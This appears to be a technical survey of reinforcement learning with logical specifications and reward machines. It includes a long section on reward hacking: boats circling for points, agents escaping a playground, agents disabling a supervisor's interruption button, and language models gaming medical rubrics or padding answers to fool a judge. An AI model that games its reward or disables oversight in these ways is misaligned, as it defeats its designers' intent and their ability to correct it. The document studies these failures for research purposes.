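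The choice of $\lambda$ matters. Suppose a robot must return to its dock infinitely often. It can patrol beside a staircase, where it has a 0.5 per cent chance per lap of falling and never getting back up. Or it can try a door that opens with probability 0.6 and leads to a patrol without danger, but if the door stays shut, the robot is stuck. The staircase route satisfies the formula with probability 0, because the robot will fall sooner or later. The returns are:

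| | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Door | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With $\lambda = 0.99$, the robot often collects its reward before it falls, so it learns to use the staircase. In this example, any $\lambda$ above about 0.993 gives the right answer. If the chance of falling were a hundred times smaller, $\lambda$ would have to be above 0.9999. Alur and colleagues state that, for every environment and formula, any $\lambda$ above some threshold gives the right answer, but the threshold depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

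The same is true of a scheme with two discount factors. The agent receives $1-\gamma_1$ at each accepting state, where the discount factor is $\gamma_1$, and nothing elsewhere, where the discount factor $\gamma_2$ is closer to 1. The time between visits then costs little, and a run that visits accepting states for ever earns close to

$$(1-\gamma_1)(1 + \gamma_1 + \gamma_1^2 + \dots) = 1$$

In practice, designers pick a discount factor close to 1 and hope that it is above the threshold. However, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) note in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as the discount factor approaches 1. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2025) criticises existing schemes because users cannot tell which settings ensure optimality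 and because the schemes need too many samples. Its method needs fewer samples because it replays experience for other automaton states, much as CRM does for reward machines.

### Average rewards without resets

Kazemi and colleagues avoid discounting, but they restrict both the formulas and the environments. Their method, which appeared in full in March 2026, accepts only formulas whose truth does not depend on any finite beginning of the run. "Return to the dock infinitely often" and "from some point on, keep the pole up" qualify. "Never enter O" is excluded because a single early entry violates it permanently. A designer can change it to "from some point on, never enter O", but that allows the agent to enter O any finite number of times first.

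The environment must let the agent get from any state to any other, except for some states that it may leave for good early on. This condition rules out the broken robot in the dock example. Without such dead ends, a reward of 1 per visit is enough for the dock task, because a fixed policy with an average reward above 0 must keep returning to the dock.

More complicated formulas need an automaton, and adding its state can introduce steps that the agent cannot undo, even if the environment has none. Kazemi and colleagues therefore construct reward machines that keep every combined state within reach. The agent then learns by differential Q-learning, which replaces the discount factor with a running estimate $\bar r$ of the average reward. After each step, it computes the error

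$$\Delta = r - \bar r + \max_{a'} q(s', a') - q(s, a)$$

and adjusts both $q(s, a)$ and $\bar r$ in proportion to it. A reward therefore counts as good news only if it is better than the agent's usual reward.

In the tests, this method reliably found optimal policies in one uninterrupted run, even where earlier methods failed because the automaton had introduced irreversible steps. Without resets, it needed about as much training as earlier methods that could reset the environment. It can also maximise a second average reward, such as energy saved, among the policies that satisfy the formula with the highest probability. The proof guarantees convergence only in the limit, so the user still does not know how many steps are enough.

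## How wrong formulas and bonuses produce unintended behaviour

Even when a reward matches its formula exactly, the agent may satisfy the formula in a way that nobody wanted if the formula leaves something out. Faulty bonuses have a similar effect, as with the bicycle agent that rode in circles. Reward hacking is the general term for obtaining high reward through behaviour that the designer did not intend.

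### When one reward can stand in for another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a proxy reward, which the agent trains on, with a true reward, which measures what the designer wants. With $J$ for the expected return, the pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

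Training that moves the agent from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like progress but makes the real result worse.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, while the owner prefers the two rooms. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot only chooses which rooms to clean. It gives no reward for the kitchen, but it never reverses the owner's preference between two sets of rooms.

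The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time and otherwise cleaning nothing earns 0.5 under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the first policy is better under the proxy but worse under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Their simplest proof relies on the fact that expected returns average when an agent picks at random between two policies. The probability of satisfying a formula averages in the same way, so replacing the reward with a formula does not avoid the problem.

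The definition is very strict, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, since training may never find the policies that exploit it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy.

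### A constraint nobody wrote down

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. In one, two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable walls. The first version of the playground had no edge, and the hiders, who had a head start, learned to pick up a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers.

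The hiders' task is roughly the formula G ¬seen, and a run like this satisfies it. The designers had assumed that the hiders would stay in the playground, which would be a second constraint, G inside. They added outer walls and a penalty for leaving. The agents then found other exploits, such as pushing ramps through the new walls so that the seekers could not use them.

In another of these accounts, teams of agents had to win small battles in the game StarCraft II. The agents learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units, and the game's own computer player then took over and fought well. The rewards rose during training, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. The agents met the goal "win the battle" because it did not require them to win it themselves.

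Once designers notice that a constraint is missing, a logical specification makes the omission easier to correct, because they can add the constraint without adjusting any weights.

### Clauses that never come into play

The formula G (request → F grant) means that every request is eventually granted. A run without requests satisfies it, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction, so an agent that can prevent requests never has to learn to grant one.

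Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, gives an example on FrozenLake, a standard grid on which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. An extra clause requires an agent that steps on a cell called "act" to visit "reset" later:

$$\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{goal} \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{hole} \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}(\mathit{act} \to \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{reset})$$

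Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One crosses "act" and then "reset", while the other crosses neither. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward.

To find out whether the reset clause mattered, Bacchiani replaces *reset* with "false", which turns the last part of the formula into G ¬act. The route that avoids "act" still satisfies the new formula, so the clause did no work on that route. The other route violates it. With $\varphi'$ for the altered formula, the vacuity of the clause under a policy is

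$$V(\pi) = 1 - \Pr_{\tau \sim \pi}(\tau \not\models \varphi' \mid \tau \models \varphi)$$

This is the share of successful runs in which the clause made no difference.

Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each of three rewards. Agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula had an average vacuity 0.24 higher than other agents that performed equally well, while agents that also received potential-based shaping had an average vacuity 0.17 lower. These two rewards have the same optimal policies, so the shaping influenced which of several equally good policies the agents learned. In a taxi task, every agent avoided the situation that would have required a maintenance visit.

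The owner of a taxi may want it to avoid maintenance. But successful runs in which it does so provide no evidence of what it would do if the warning light came on anyway.

### Empty specifications that pass a proof

Vacuity is also a problem when a language model learns to write specifications. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, whose built-in verifier proves that a program meets its specification. The verifier accepts `ensures true` for every program, because that specification places no condition on the output.

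The reward had four stages: 0.05 for producing readable code, 0.15 if it compiled, 0.30 if the verifier accepted it, and up to 0.50 for the strength of the specification. An empty specification would have earned 0.50 from the first three stages, while a meaningful one that compiled but failed verification would have earned only 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore gave 0 to empty specifications, as well as to answers that changed the program or used `assume` statements to bypass the proof.

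This does not catch specifications that are merely weak. For a program that returns the largest number in a list, "the result is at least as large as every element" is provable, but it also allows a result of 100 for the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. Huang and colleagues therefore built negative tests by running each program and replacing its output with a wrong one. The last stage of the reward was 0.50 times the share of these tests that the specification rejected. In an example with four tests, the weak specification rejects one and earns 0.125. If it also requires the result to be in the list, it rejects three and earns 0.375.

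The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, had eight attempts at each of 232 programs that it had not trained on. It produced a provable specification for 16.8 per cent of the programs, up from 11.2 per cent before reinforcement learning, and the share of negative tests it rejected rose from 21.4 to 27.0 per cent. A smaller model trained without the verification reward had a rejection rate well above that of the full method, but it produced fewer provable specifications than before reinforcement learning.

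The negative tests come from the program's actual behaviour, so a specification that accurately describes a bug gets a perfect score. For a robot's task, a person could instead write down some unacceptable runs and check that the formula rejects them. Checking a run in which the hiders leave the playground would have shown that G ¬seen wrongly accepts it.

### Bonuses the agent can collect again

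In the best-known case of a repeated bonus, OpenAI trained an agent in 2016 on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The reward was the game's score, which increases when the boat hits targets along the course. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

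StarCraft agents were rewarded for the damage they inflicted. Some enemy units have shields that regenerate, so the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again.

An automaton can remove this fault. Suppose a reward machine pays 1 for each of the three targets in order and 1 for the finish:

| What the boat does | Machine state | Reward with repeated bonuses | Reward from the machine |
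|---|---|---|---|
| hits all three targets | u₀ → u₁ → u₂ → u₃ | 3 | 3 |
| circles and hits them again | stays in u₃ | 3 | 0 |
| crosses the finish line | u₃ → done | 1 | 1 |

After the first circle, the boat gets more reward only by finishing. If the boat may hit the targets in any order, the machine has to track which ones the boat has hit, which takes eight states before the finish instead of four.

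This works only if the reward machine rewards progress and has no loop that gives a reward on every pass. A reward machine can also reward an agent for standing still, as it did when the cart in Gómez Ruiz and colleagues' work stayed on the left to collect a reward of 2 per step. A patrol task does need a rewarded loop, so its designer has to check that the agent cannot complete the loop without patrolling.

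Leaving out all bonuses is often impractical. In two grid tasks where agents had to visit colours in order, Bacchiani found that rewarding agents only for satisfying the formula produced no successful policy in 28 and 11 training runs respectively, even with up to two million episodes. With potential-based shaping, whose bonuses cancel out over an episode, every training run succeeded.

### Sub-goals and penalties that work against the task

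A bonus that an agent can collect only once can still leave it stuck. Dharna and colleagues describe Minecraft agents trained with rewards for the items a player needs on the way to a diamond. A player must make a crafting table before making a wooden pickaxe. The agents could make an item appear without crafting it by clicking on it in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment, and the reward program counted this as success. The agents therefore collected the reward for a crafting table but had no table to make the pickaxe with.

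The labels were wrong in that case, but the same thing can happen with correct ones. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* gives the example of a robot that must reach a middle region and then a goal. Part of the middle region is a trap the robot cannot leave. If the robot enters the trap, it completes its first sub-goal and earns any bonus for it, but can never reach the goal.

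Penalties cause a different problem. If a detour reduces the reward by 8 and breaking a rule reduces it by 5, an agent that maximises reward will break the rule. Bacchiani tested a grid in which a supervisor may interrupt the agent, and the agent can press a button that disables the interruption. Of 50 agents trained on the task reward alone, 47 pressed the button. The agents trained on the formula F goal ∧ G ¬button never did. They satisfied the formula half the time, the highest rate possible in that environment. Under the formula, reaching the goal is worth nothing once the agent has pressed the button, so saving time can't make up for pressing it.

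### Which errors do harm

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty rewards in four environments: motorway traffic, a simulated epidemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. They trained agents on each faulty reward, mainly varying the size of the neural network, and measured the true reward the agents earned.

| Kind of error | Example | Faulty rewards that led to harm |
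|---|---|---|
| wrong weights | too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| wrong measure | average speed instead of travel time | 3 of 4 |
| too narrow a scope | speed measured only near a junction | 1 of 1 |

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. When the reward was average speed, small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. Average speed went up because more cars were on the motorway than waiting to join it. Average travel time also went up, because the waiting car never got through.

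Pan and colleagues chose these nine errors themselves, so the counts don't estimate how often such errors do harm in practice. Whether an error does harm may also depend on the amount of training. In the Atari game, too small a penalty for jerky movement did no harm as the network grew, but longer training eventually lowered the true reward.

A formula in plain LTL has no weights to get wrong, but whoever chooses its propositions can still make the other two kinds of error. For example, the proposition "average speed above 60" would produce the same unintended behaviour in a traffic controller as the speed reward did.

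### Language models and lists of criteria

Many developers now train language models with a rubric, a list of criteria that another model checks one by one. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this on medical questions with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Training raised the rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. On criteria that doctors wrote and training did not use, the score fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

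The trained model's answers were four times as long. The model wrote more than 10,000 characters in reply to "My baby has a fever" and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text. But cutting the answers by 42 per cent did not improve the score on the doctors' criteria, so length was not the main cause.

The researchers then edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recalculated the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, no more than the change of about one point from a harmless paraphrase. An answer could therefore gain reward by naming a relevant item even if it left out the most important advice.

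One remedy is to group related criteria with "and", so that the answer earns nothing for a group unless it meets all of them. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. Under a sum, meeting one more always adds 0.1. In a group of five, meeting the last criterion adds 0.5 if the answer already meets the other four, and nothing otherwise. If it meets each of the four independently with probability $p$, the expected gain is

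$$0.5 \times p^4$$

This is 0.03 for $p = 0.5$ and 0.41 for $p = 0.95$. Finishing a nearly complete group is now worth much more than a scattered fact.

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. Rewriting each group as a single description, with a condition that cancels its credit, raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8 and the rubric score to 35.0. The untrained model still scored far higher on the doctors' criteria. A language model gave all these scores. Two judge models that were given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, but both preferred the trained model's writing, so additive rubrics do not fail everywhere.

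*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model cannot rely on stock phrases that satisfy the same general criteria every time. Neither remedy addresses answers that satisfy a criterion's wording but not its meaning, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls linguistic reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models added long evaluations of their own answers to fool the checker. Temporal operators leave less room for this because they have exact meanings, but a model that judges whether a statement such as "the answer is clear" is true can still be fooled.

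### Does a logical specification prevent reward hacking?

Specifying a task as a logical formula prevents some kinds of unintended behaviour. If the agent maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, it gains nothing by repeating a sub-goal, and it cannot make up for a violation by finishing sooner. In practice, agents usually train on denser rewards, which can bring these faults back. For example, DiRL's reward for a sub-task may favour clipping an obstacle. The designer can detect this by measuring how often the trained agent satisfies the formula.

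That measurement cannot reveal a missing constraint, a vacuous clause or a badly chosen proposition. The hiders who ran away would have scored close to 100 per cent on G ¬seen. Writing the task in logic therefore moves these faults into the formula, and a high satisfaction probability may give false confidence.

### Automated repair of specifications

*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* presents AutoSpec, a program that repairs SPECTRL formulas when an agent fails to learn them. It looks for edges of the abstract graph whose success rate is below a threshold, then tries four changes in turn:

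1. It shrinks the target region to the part that successful runs have reached, and removes places where runs failed from the safe region.
2. It adds an intermediate sub-goal halfway along successful runs.
3. It restricts the starting region to the states from which the agent tends to succeed.
4. It adds a detour through another sub-goal in the graph.

In a nine-room building where the target region included a trap, the first change raised the success rate from 15 to 85 per cent. In another test, the shortest route led through a narrow passage where the agent often failed. AutoSpec marked the area as unsafe, the agent learned a longer route, and the success rate rose from 30 to 75 per cent. In randomly generated buildings with 100 rooms, DiRL alone had a success rate of 20 per cent and took 240 seconds, while AutoSpec with DiRL reached about 60 per cent and took 390 seconds.

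AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from. When the researchers combined it with the task-sampling method of Shukla and colleagues on a 100-room task, the agent never completed some sub-tasks, so AutoSpec could not repair them.

Every run that satisfies the repaired formula also satisfies the original, so the repair cannot loosen the task or correct a formula that forbids the right behaviour. The repair also starts only when the success rate is low. The hiders' strategy would not have triggered it, because an unwanted route that reliably satisfies the formula produces a high success rate.

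### Checking the runs that succeed

Vacuity checks examine successful runs, which AutoSpec does not act on. Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause, retraining the agent and comparing the two policies can mislead about whether the clause influenced training. Any policy that always satisfies the stronger formula also always satisfies the weaker one, so it is optimal for both. If the two trained agents behave differently, they may just have learned different optimal policies.

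A designer can replace part of the formula and check existing runs, as in the FrozenLake example, without retraining. If a clause is vacuous, Bacchiani recommends adding tests that force its trigger to occur, and preferring a policy that has dealt with the trigger to one that has always avoided it. So far, exact versions of these methods have been applied only to small grids and similar environments. In larger ones, the designer would have to estimate vacuity from a sample of runs.

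A vacuity check covers only the clauses in the specification, so a person still has to watch some successful runs to find missing constraints and false propositions. In the dungeon game NetHack, one agent appeared to reach a character called the Oracle in 40 per cent of runs, a task on which earlier methods had often failed. The researchers examined the runs and found that the agent had stayed on the first level and eaten a mould that causes hallucinations. Monsters then changed their appearance at every step until one next to the agent looked like the Oracle.

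## Specifications and labels learned from data or written by language models

The NetHack agent's task description was correct, but the label for "next to the Oracle" was faulty. Wrong labels are common on physical robots.

### Training a labelling function

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* treats the labelling function as an ordinary classifier. In the 350 recordings of the robot arm, a program in the simulator labelled every step with the true values of 11 propositions, such as "the red box is in the left drawer". A neural network then learned to predict these values from the positions of the gripper and the objects. The agent trained without any outside reward, using the network's labels for its own steps to advance the reward machine and learning from the resulting rewards. After that, only the final evaluation used the true labels.

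Learning one proposition at a time lets an agent learn tasks that its small set of recordings never shows in full. No recording showed the arm handling more than one box for any length of time, yet the trained arm picked up the red, blue and green boxes in order every time. For comparison, another network learned to predict the rewards of whole tasks directly from the same recordings. An agent trained on these predictions collected high predicted rewards but almost no real ones.

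Anyone who looked only at the predicted rewards would have missed that failure. The satisfaction probability can also hide failures, because it is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it. If the same labelling function is used for training and testing, an agent that exploits the function's errors passes the test, so the test needs labels from another source, such as a person watching the runs.

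### One false "sub-goal reached"

Suppose the coffee robot's sensor reports coffee on an empty cell. The machine moves from u₀ to u₁, and no later event moves it back. The robot then follows its policy for u₁ and walks to the office with nothing to deliver. With a 1 per cent chance of a false report at each step, the chance of at least one in 50 steps is about 40 per cent. A missed detection is less harmful in this task, because the machine stays in u₀ and the robot can step on the coffee cell again.

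During training, the false report also earns the robot a reward of 1 for arriving without coffee. Random errors of this kind mostly slow learning. A classifier that is always wrong about the same cell is more dangerous, since the agent can learn to go there.

Parac and colleagues calculate how far to trust a single report. Their office has 108 cells, two of them with coffee. The sensor reports coffee on 99 per cent of visits to those two cells and stays silent on 99 per cent of visits to the others. If the robot is equally likely to be in any cell, the probability that a report is true is

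$$\frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65$$

About a third of the reports are false, even though the sensor is right 99 per cent of the time. Sub-goals are usually rare, so even a small error rate on the cells without one produces many false reports.

An attacker can also cause these errors. Parac and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which wrong labels made trained agents skip necessary sub-tasks or pursue the wrong goals. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* warns that crafted inputs could convince an agent that it has reached a sub-goal or respected a constraint. The formula offers no protection because it is evaluated only on the labels.

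### Acting on uncertain labels

The simplest remedy is to accept a report only if its probability is above a threshold. Parac and colleagues tried this with sensors whose reports were true 80 per cent of the time. A threshold of 0.7 worked well, but 0.9 rejected every report, so the program could not learn a reward machine.

Their own method, Prob-IRM, keeps a probability for every machine state. After the coffee report above, it assigns 0.65 to u₁ and 0.35 to u₀. The policy receives these probabilities and the robot's position. The reward for a step is the increase in the probability of "done" minus the increase in the probability of "failed".

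This calculation treats every report as new evidence. If the robot stays on the same cell and the sensor reports coffee twice more, the probability of u₁ rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although the sensor may just be repeating one mistake. Parac and colleagues found that this had little practical effect in their tests. An earlier method trains a recurrent network to recognise such repeated errors, but it needs perfect labels during training.

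The main tests varied the reliability of the sensor for the first sub-goal, so that 100, 90 or 80 per cent of its reports were true. The 80 per cent setting is less extreme than it sounds, because on the map above it corresponds to a coffee sensor that is right 99.5 per cent of the time. Prob-IRM also had to learn the reward machine, but in most tasks it ended up performing about as well as agents given a correct machine from the start. An older method that assumes perfect labels did well in the office tasks without noise but much worse with it. A recurrent network given the same labels never solved the office tasks reliably.

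Task length was the main obstacle. At the 80 per cent setting, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but did worse with four and far worse with five. Prob-IRM learns from sampled copies of each run, and each copy keeps each report with the probability that it is true. A copy of a successful run therefore keeps all its sub-goals with probability $0.8^3 = 0.51$ for three places and $0.8^5 = 0.33$ for five, even without counting false reports.

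A more realistic test used simple classifiers as sensors, trained on 1,000 random runs. Their accuracy was measured by F1, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with both missed and false detections. The mail sensor averaged 0.95, the office sensor 0.72 and the decoration sensor 0.59. The safety constraint depends on the decoration sensor, which was the least reliable. One likely reason for its low score is that breaking a decoration ends the run, so each run provides at most one example to learn from. With these sensors, even agents with the correct machine fell short of the best possible performance.

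A correct machine also does not always perform best with noisy labels. When all the sensors for the coffee task were unreliable, the learned machine did better than the hand-written one. In the hand-written machine, the probability of being "done" rose a little at every step and could become high enough to end a run too early. It rose more slowly in the learned machine.

All these results assume that the agent knows for certain when a run has ended and whether it succeeded, for instance because a person is supervising.

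### Inferring the reward machine from runs

If nobody has written down the task, a program can search for the smallest reward machine that explains the agent's runs. Each run counts as a success, a failure or unfinished, and the machine has to end in the matching kind of state. For the coffee task, leaving decorations aside, the search might go like this:

1. The first machine has one state and never finishes. The robot wanders until, by luck, it picks up coffee, enters the office and succeeds.
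2. The smallest machine that fits this run moves to "done" on reaching the office. It ignores the coffee.
3. The robot enters the office without coffee, and the run continues. This contradicts the machine.
4. The program searches again and finds the machine with u₀ and u₁.

With noisy labels, a single contradiction may be a sensor error. Prob-IRM therefore gives each example a weight and searches for the machine that best balances size against the total weight of the examples it gets wrong. It starts a new search only when the machine's average error over many runs is too high. In the task of fetching coffee and mail, small weights produced machines too simple to solve the task reliably. The search took less than 1 per cent of the running time on the two delivery tasks. On the task of visiting four places at the 80 per cent setting, it took 27 per cent on average and 75 per cent in the worst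 case.

A neural model can learn the labels and the reward machine together. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) uses one network to turn each observation into probabilities over a few unnamed symbols, and replaces the machine's transitions and rewards with tables of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts the network and the tables until the model predicts the rewards the agent has received. The policy then gets the model's current state as an extra input.

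Dewidar and Umili tested this on a grid where the agent had to visit items, sometimes in order and sometimes while avoiding others. The agent saw either its coordinates or an image. The method generally earned more than a recurrent network, especially on tasks with something to avoid, probably because each violation brings an immediate penalty that is easy to learn from. Allowing 30 machine states instead of 5 made little difference. They set the number of symbols to the true number, which a user would not normally know. The comparison covers only rewards, not whether a person could read the task from the learned machine.

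### When several machines fit the same runs

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, start from even less information. Their program is given no rewards or labels, only how an expert acts after each possible history. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. The successful coffee robot, for example, goes left on its first visit to (4, 6) and down on its second, so something in between must have changed the machine's state. A solver searches for every combination of labels and transitions that puts the two histories in each such pair in different states.

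Short histories leave many possibilities. In a 4 × 4 warehouse, a robot had to alternate between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding four dangerous cells. More than 150,000 combinations fitted the histories of up to three steps. With nine steps, only 12 remained, and they differed only in the names of the states and labels.

Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ are always enough, where $|S|$ is the number of cells and $u_{\max}$ is the largest number of machine states allowed. For 16 cells and four machine states, that length is 256 steps, and there are far too many such histories for a computer to list them all. Even at nine steps, a patrol of four rooms produced 414 million pairs of histories.

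Their remedy is to check fewer, better-chosen pairs. The program takes a sample of the remaining candidates and looks for two histories that about half of them assign to the same machine state and the other half to different states. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, the program rules out half of the sampled candidates. In the warehouse, with a sample of 100 candidates, all 15 trials found the right machine by a depth of 12 steps, whereas randomly chosen pairs had ruled out almost no candidates by a depth of 20. On the patrol task, the method stored 292,000 pairs instead of 414 million and halved the total computing time. It still needs a model of the environment and exact knowledge of the expert's action probabilities, and Shehab and colleagues present it as a foundation for practical methods.

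Two labelled machines are called policy-equivalent in an environment if they lead to the same optimal behaviour there. It makes no difference which one the program finds unless the environment changes. Suppose the only way into the office is through the coffee room. Parac and colleagues point out that a search for the smallest machine will then leave out the coffee, because the contradiction in step 3 never happens. The smaller machine is consistent with every run, but if someone later opens a second door, it will reward the robot for arriving without coffee.

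A new task can also need distinctions that the old one did not. In the warehouse, the program correctly gave all the ordinary cells the same label. If one of them contains a charging station, the learned labels don't distinguish it from the others, so nobody can use them to write "recharge, then go to the pickup point". The labels in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* take more human effort, but they have names that a person can use in a new formula.

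### Reward machines written by language models

A language model can write the reward machine from an English description. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, on four tasks in a grid of coloured shapes, without any special training. The prompt explained the output format, the environment and the meaning of each proposition, then described the task. Each model made five attempts per task, and the researchers checked by hand whether the machine matched the description exactly.

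The o3 model was right in all 20 attempts. GPT-4o was right every time on three of the four tasks but wrong every time on the fourth. That task was to visit all six objects, with both red ones before any blue one and both blue ones before any green one. The researchers' own machine for this task has 10 states and 18 transitions. Each of GPT-4o's five versions had one wrong transition, which changed the behaviour that the machine rewards.

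The descriptions were unusually complete. A person might describe the fourth task in one sentence, as the paper does in its list of tasks. The prompt adds that the two shapes of a colour may come in either order, that the reward comes only at the end, and that any object out of order ends the run with a reward of 0. Because the language model did not have to make these decisions, the tests show that it can translate a precise description but provide little evidence of how it would fill the gaps in a vague one.

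Checking a machine with 18 transitions by hand is slow, but a program can do part of the work. Five propositions give 32 possible labels, so a machine with 10 states has at most 320 combinations of state and label. A program can search all of them for a path that breaks a stated rule, such as a rewarded run that reaches a blue object before both red ones. This search would catch a wrong transition if one of the rules covers it, but it would not find a constraint that nobody wrote down. It also would not settle what the propositions mean, such as whether a box counts as "lifted" when the gripper has only tilted it.

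The check also cannot show whether the description matches what the person wanted. In the paper's list of tasks, the safety task is to visit a red, a blue and then a green object while avoiding triangles. The description given to the language models puts green before blue. This may be only a slip in the write-up, but a machine that follows the description perfectly would reward the wrong order for the listed task.

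## What happens to safety when sub-tasks are combined

If a robot completes each of twenty sub-tasks 99 per cent of the time, it completes all twenty only about 82 per cent of the time ($0.99^{20}$). To complete all twenty 95 per cent of the time, it would have to succeed at each sub-task about 99.74 per cent of the time, which means failing about once in 390 attempts instead of once in 100.

This calculation works even if the failures are not independent, but the 99 per cent success rate has to hold from wherever the previous sub-task ended. A rate measured from other starting states may be a poor guide.

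### The handover between two policies

Suppose a robot has to drive down a corridor to a door, stop, and turn into a side passage. It can brake at 1 metre per second squared, and a wall stands 1 metre beyond the door. The first policy learns to reach the door as fast as possible and arrives at 2 metres per second. It never hits anything in training because its runs end at the door. The second policy never hits anything in training either, because its runs start from a standstill at the door. When the robot runs the two policies in sequence, it passes the door at 2 metres per second, needs $2^2/2 = 2$ metres to stop, and hits the wall.

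DiRL would train the second policy from the states where the first one ends. That helps when the second policy hasn't been trained on those states, but in this corridor no policy could stop the robot in time, so the first policy has to change. The robot can stop within a metre from any speed up to $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.4 metres per second. The first sub-goal should therefore be "at the door, at no more than 1.4 metres per second".

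Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, state the general rule as two conditions. From every state in a sub-task's entry region, the policy must reach the exit region without a violation. And every state in the exit region must lie in the entry region of the next sub-task:

$$\text{exit}_i \subseteq \text{entry}_{i+1}$$

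The robot stays safe through any number of sub-tasks if it starts in the first entry region and both conditions hold. In the corridor, the first policy's exit region included speeds outside the second policy's entry region.

### Training for the worst next sub-task

When the order of the sub-tasks can vary, each one has to end in a state from which the agent can complete any sub-task that might come next. Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues studied this in *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization* (2023), using a model racing car on tracks built from five kinds of segment. A car that learns only to reach the end of each segment may arrive close to a wall and facing it. In their second environment, a robot passed through a series of identical rooms, each with three exits. If it left through the left half of an exit, it had trouble reaching the right-hand exit of the next room.

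Their remedy treats training as a game against an adversary who chooses the next sub-task. When a sub-task ends in state $s$, the training target includes the value

$$\min_{\sigma'} V(s, \sigma')$$

where $V(s, \sigma')$ is the estimated return from starting sub-task $\sigma'$ there. A car that ends a segment facing a wall gets a low value, even if one of the five segments would still be easy from that position. In finite environments, a version of Q-learning with this target converges to the policies with the best worst-case return. The user can also restrict the adversary to realistic sequences.

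The tests used up to 5 rooms and up to 25 track segments, with the sequence chosen either at random or by a program searching for the hardest one. Both new algorithms did better than all four alternatives. One alternative trained each policy from the states earlier policies had reached, much as DiRL does, but it failed on long sequences, so training from the right starting states was not enough. However, the reward consisted only of the distance to the exit and a bonus for reaching it, so the method does not limit how often the car crashes.

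### What "ensuring" leaves open

Since `ensuring` applies its constraint to every edge of the abstract graph, there is no gap between sub-tasks in which the constraint lapses.

A constraint such as "avoid the wall" concerns only the present state. It is still satisfied when the robot passes the door at 2 metres per second, even if the robot can no longer avoid hitting the wall. Likewise, "fuel > 0" is satisfied after a first leg that leaves too little fuel for the second.

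The formula also doesn't specify what to do after a failure. Once the robot hits one obstacle, the formula is false and stays false no matter how many more it hits. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, a robot that violates a constraint keeps following its current policy indefinitely. A quadcopter would need a better response, such as a landing policy that works from the states where failures tend to happen.

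### Crashes and timeouts

Consider two policies for the same task:

| | Completes the task | Crashes | Runs out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Policy B | 89% | 0% | 11% |

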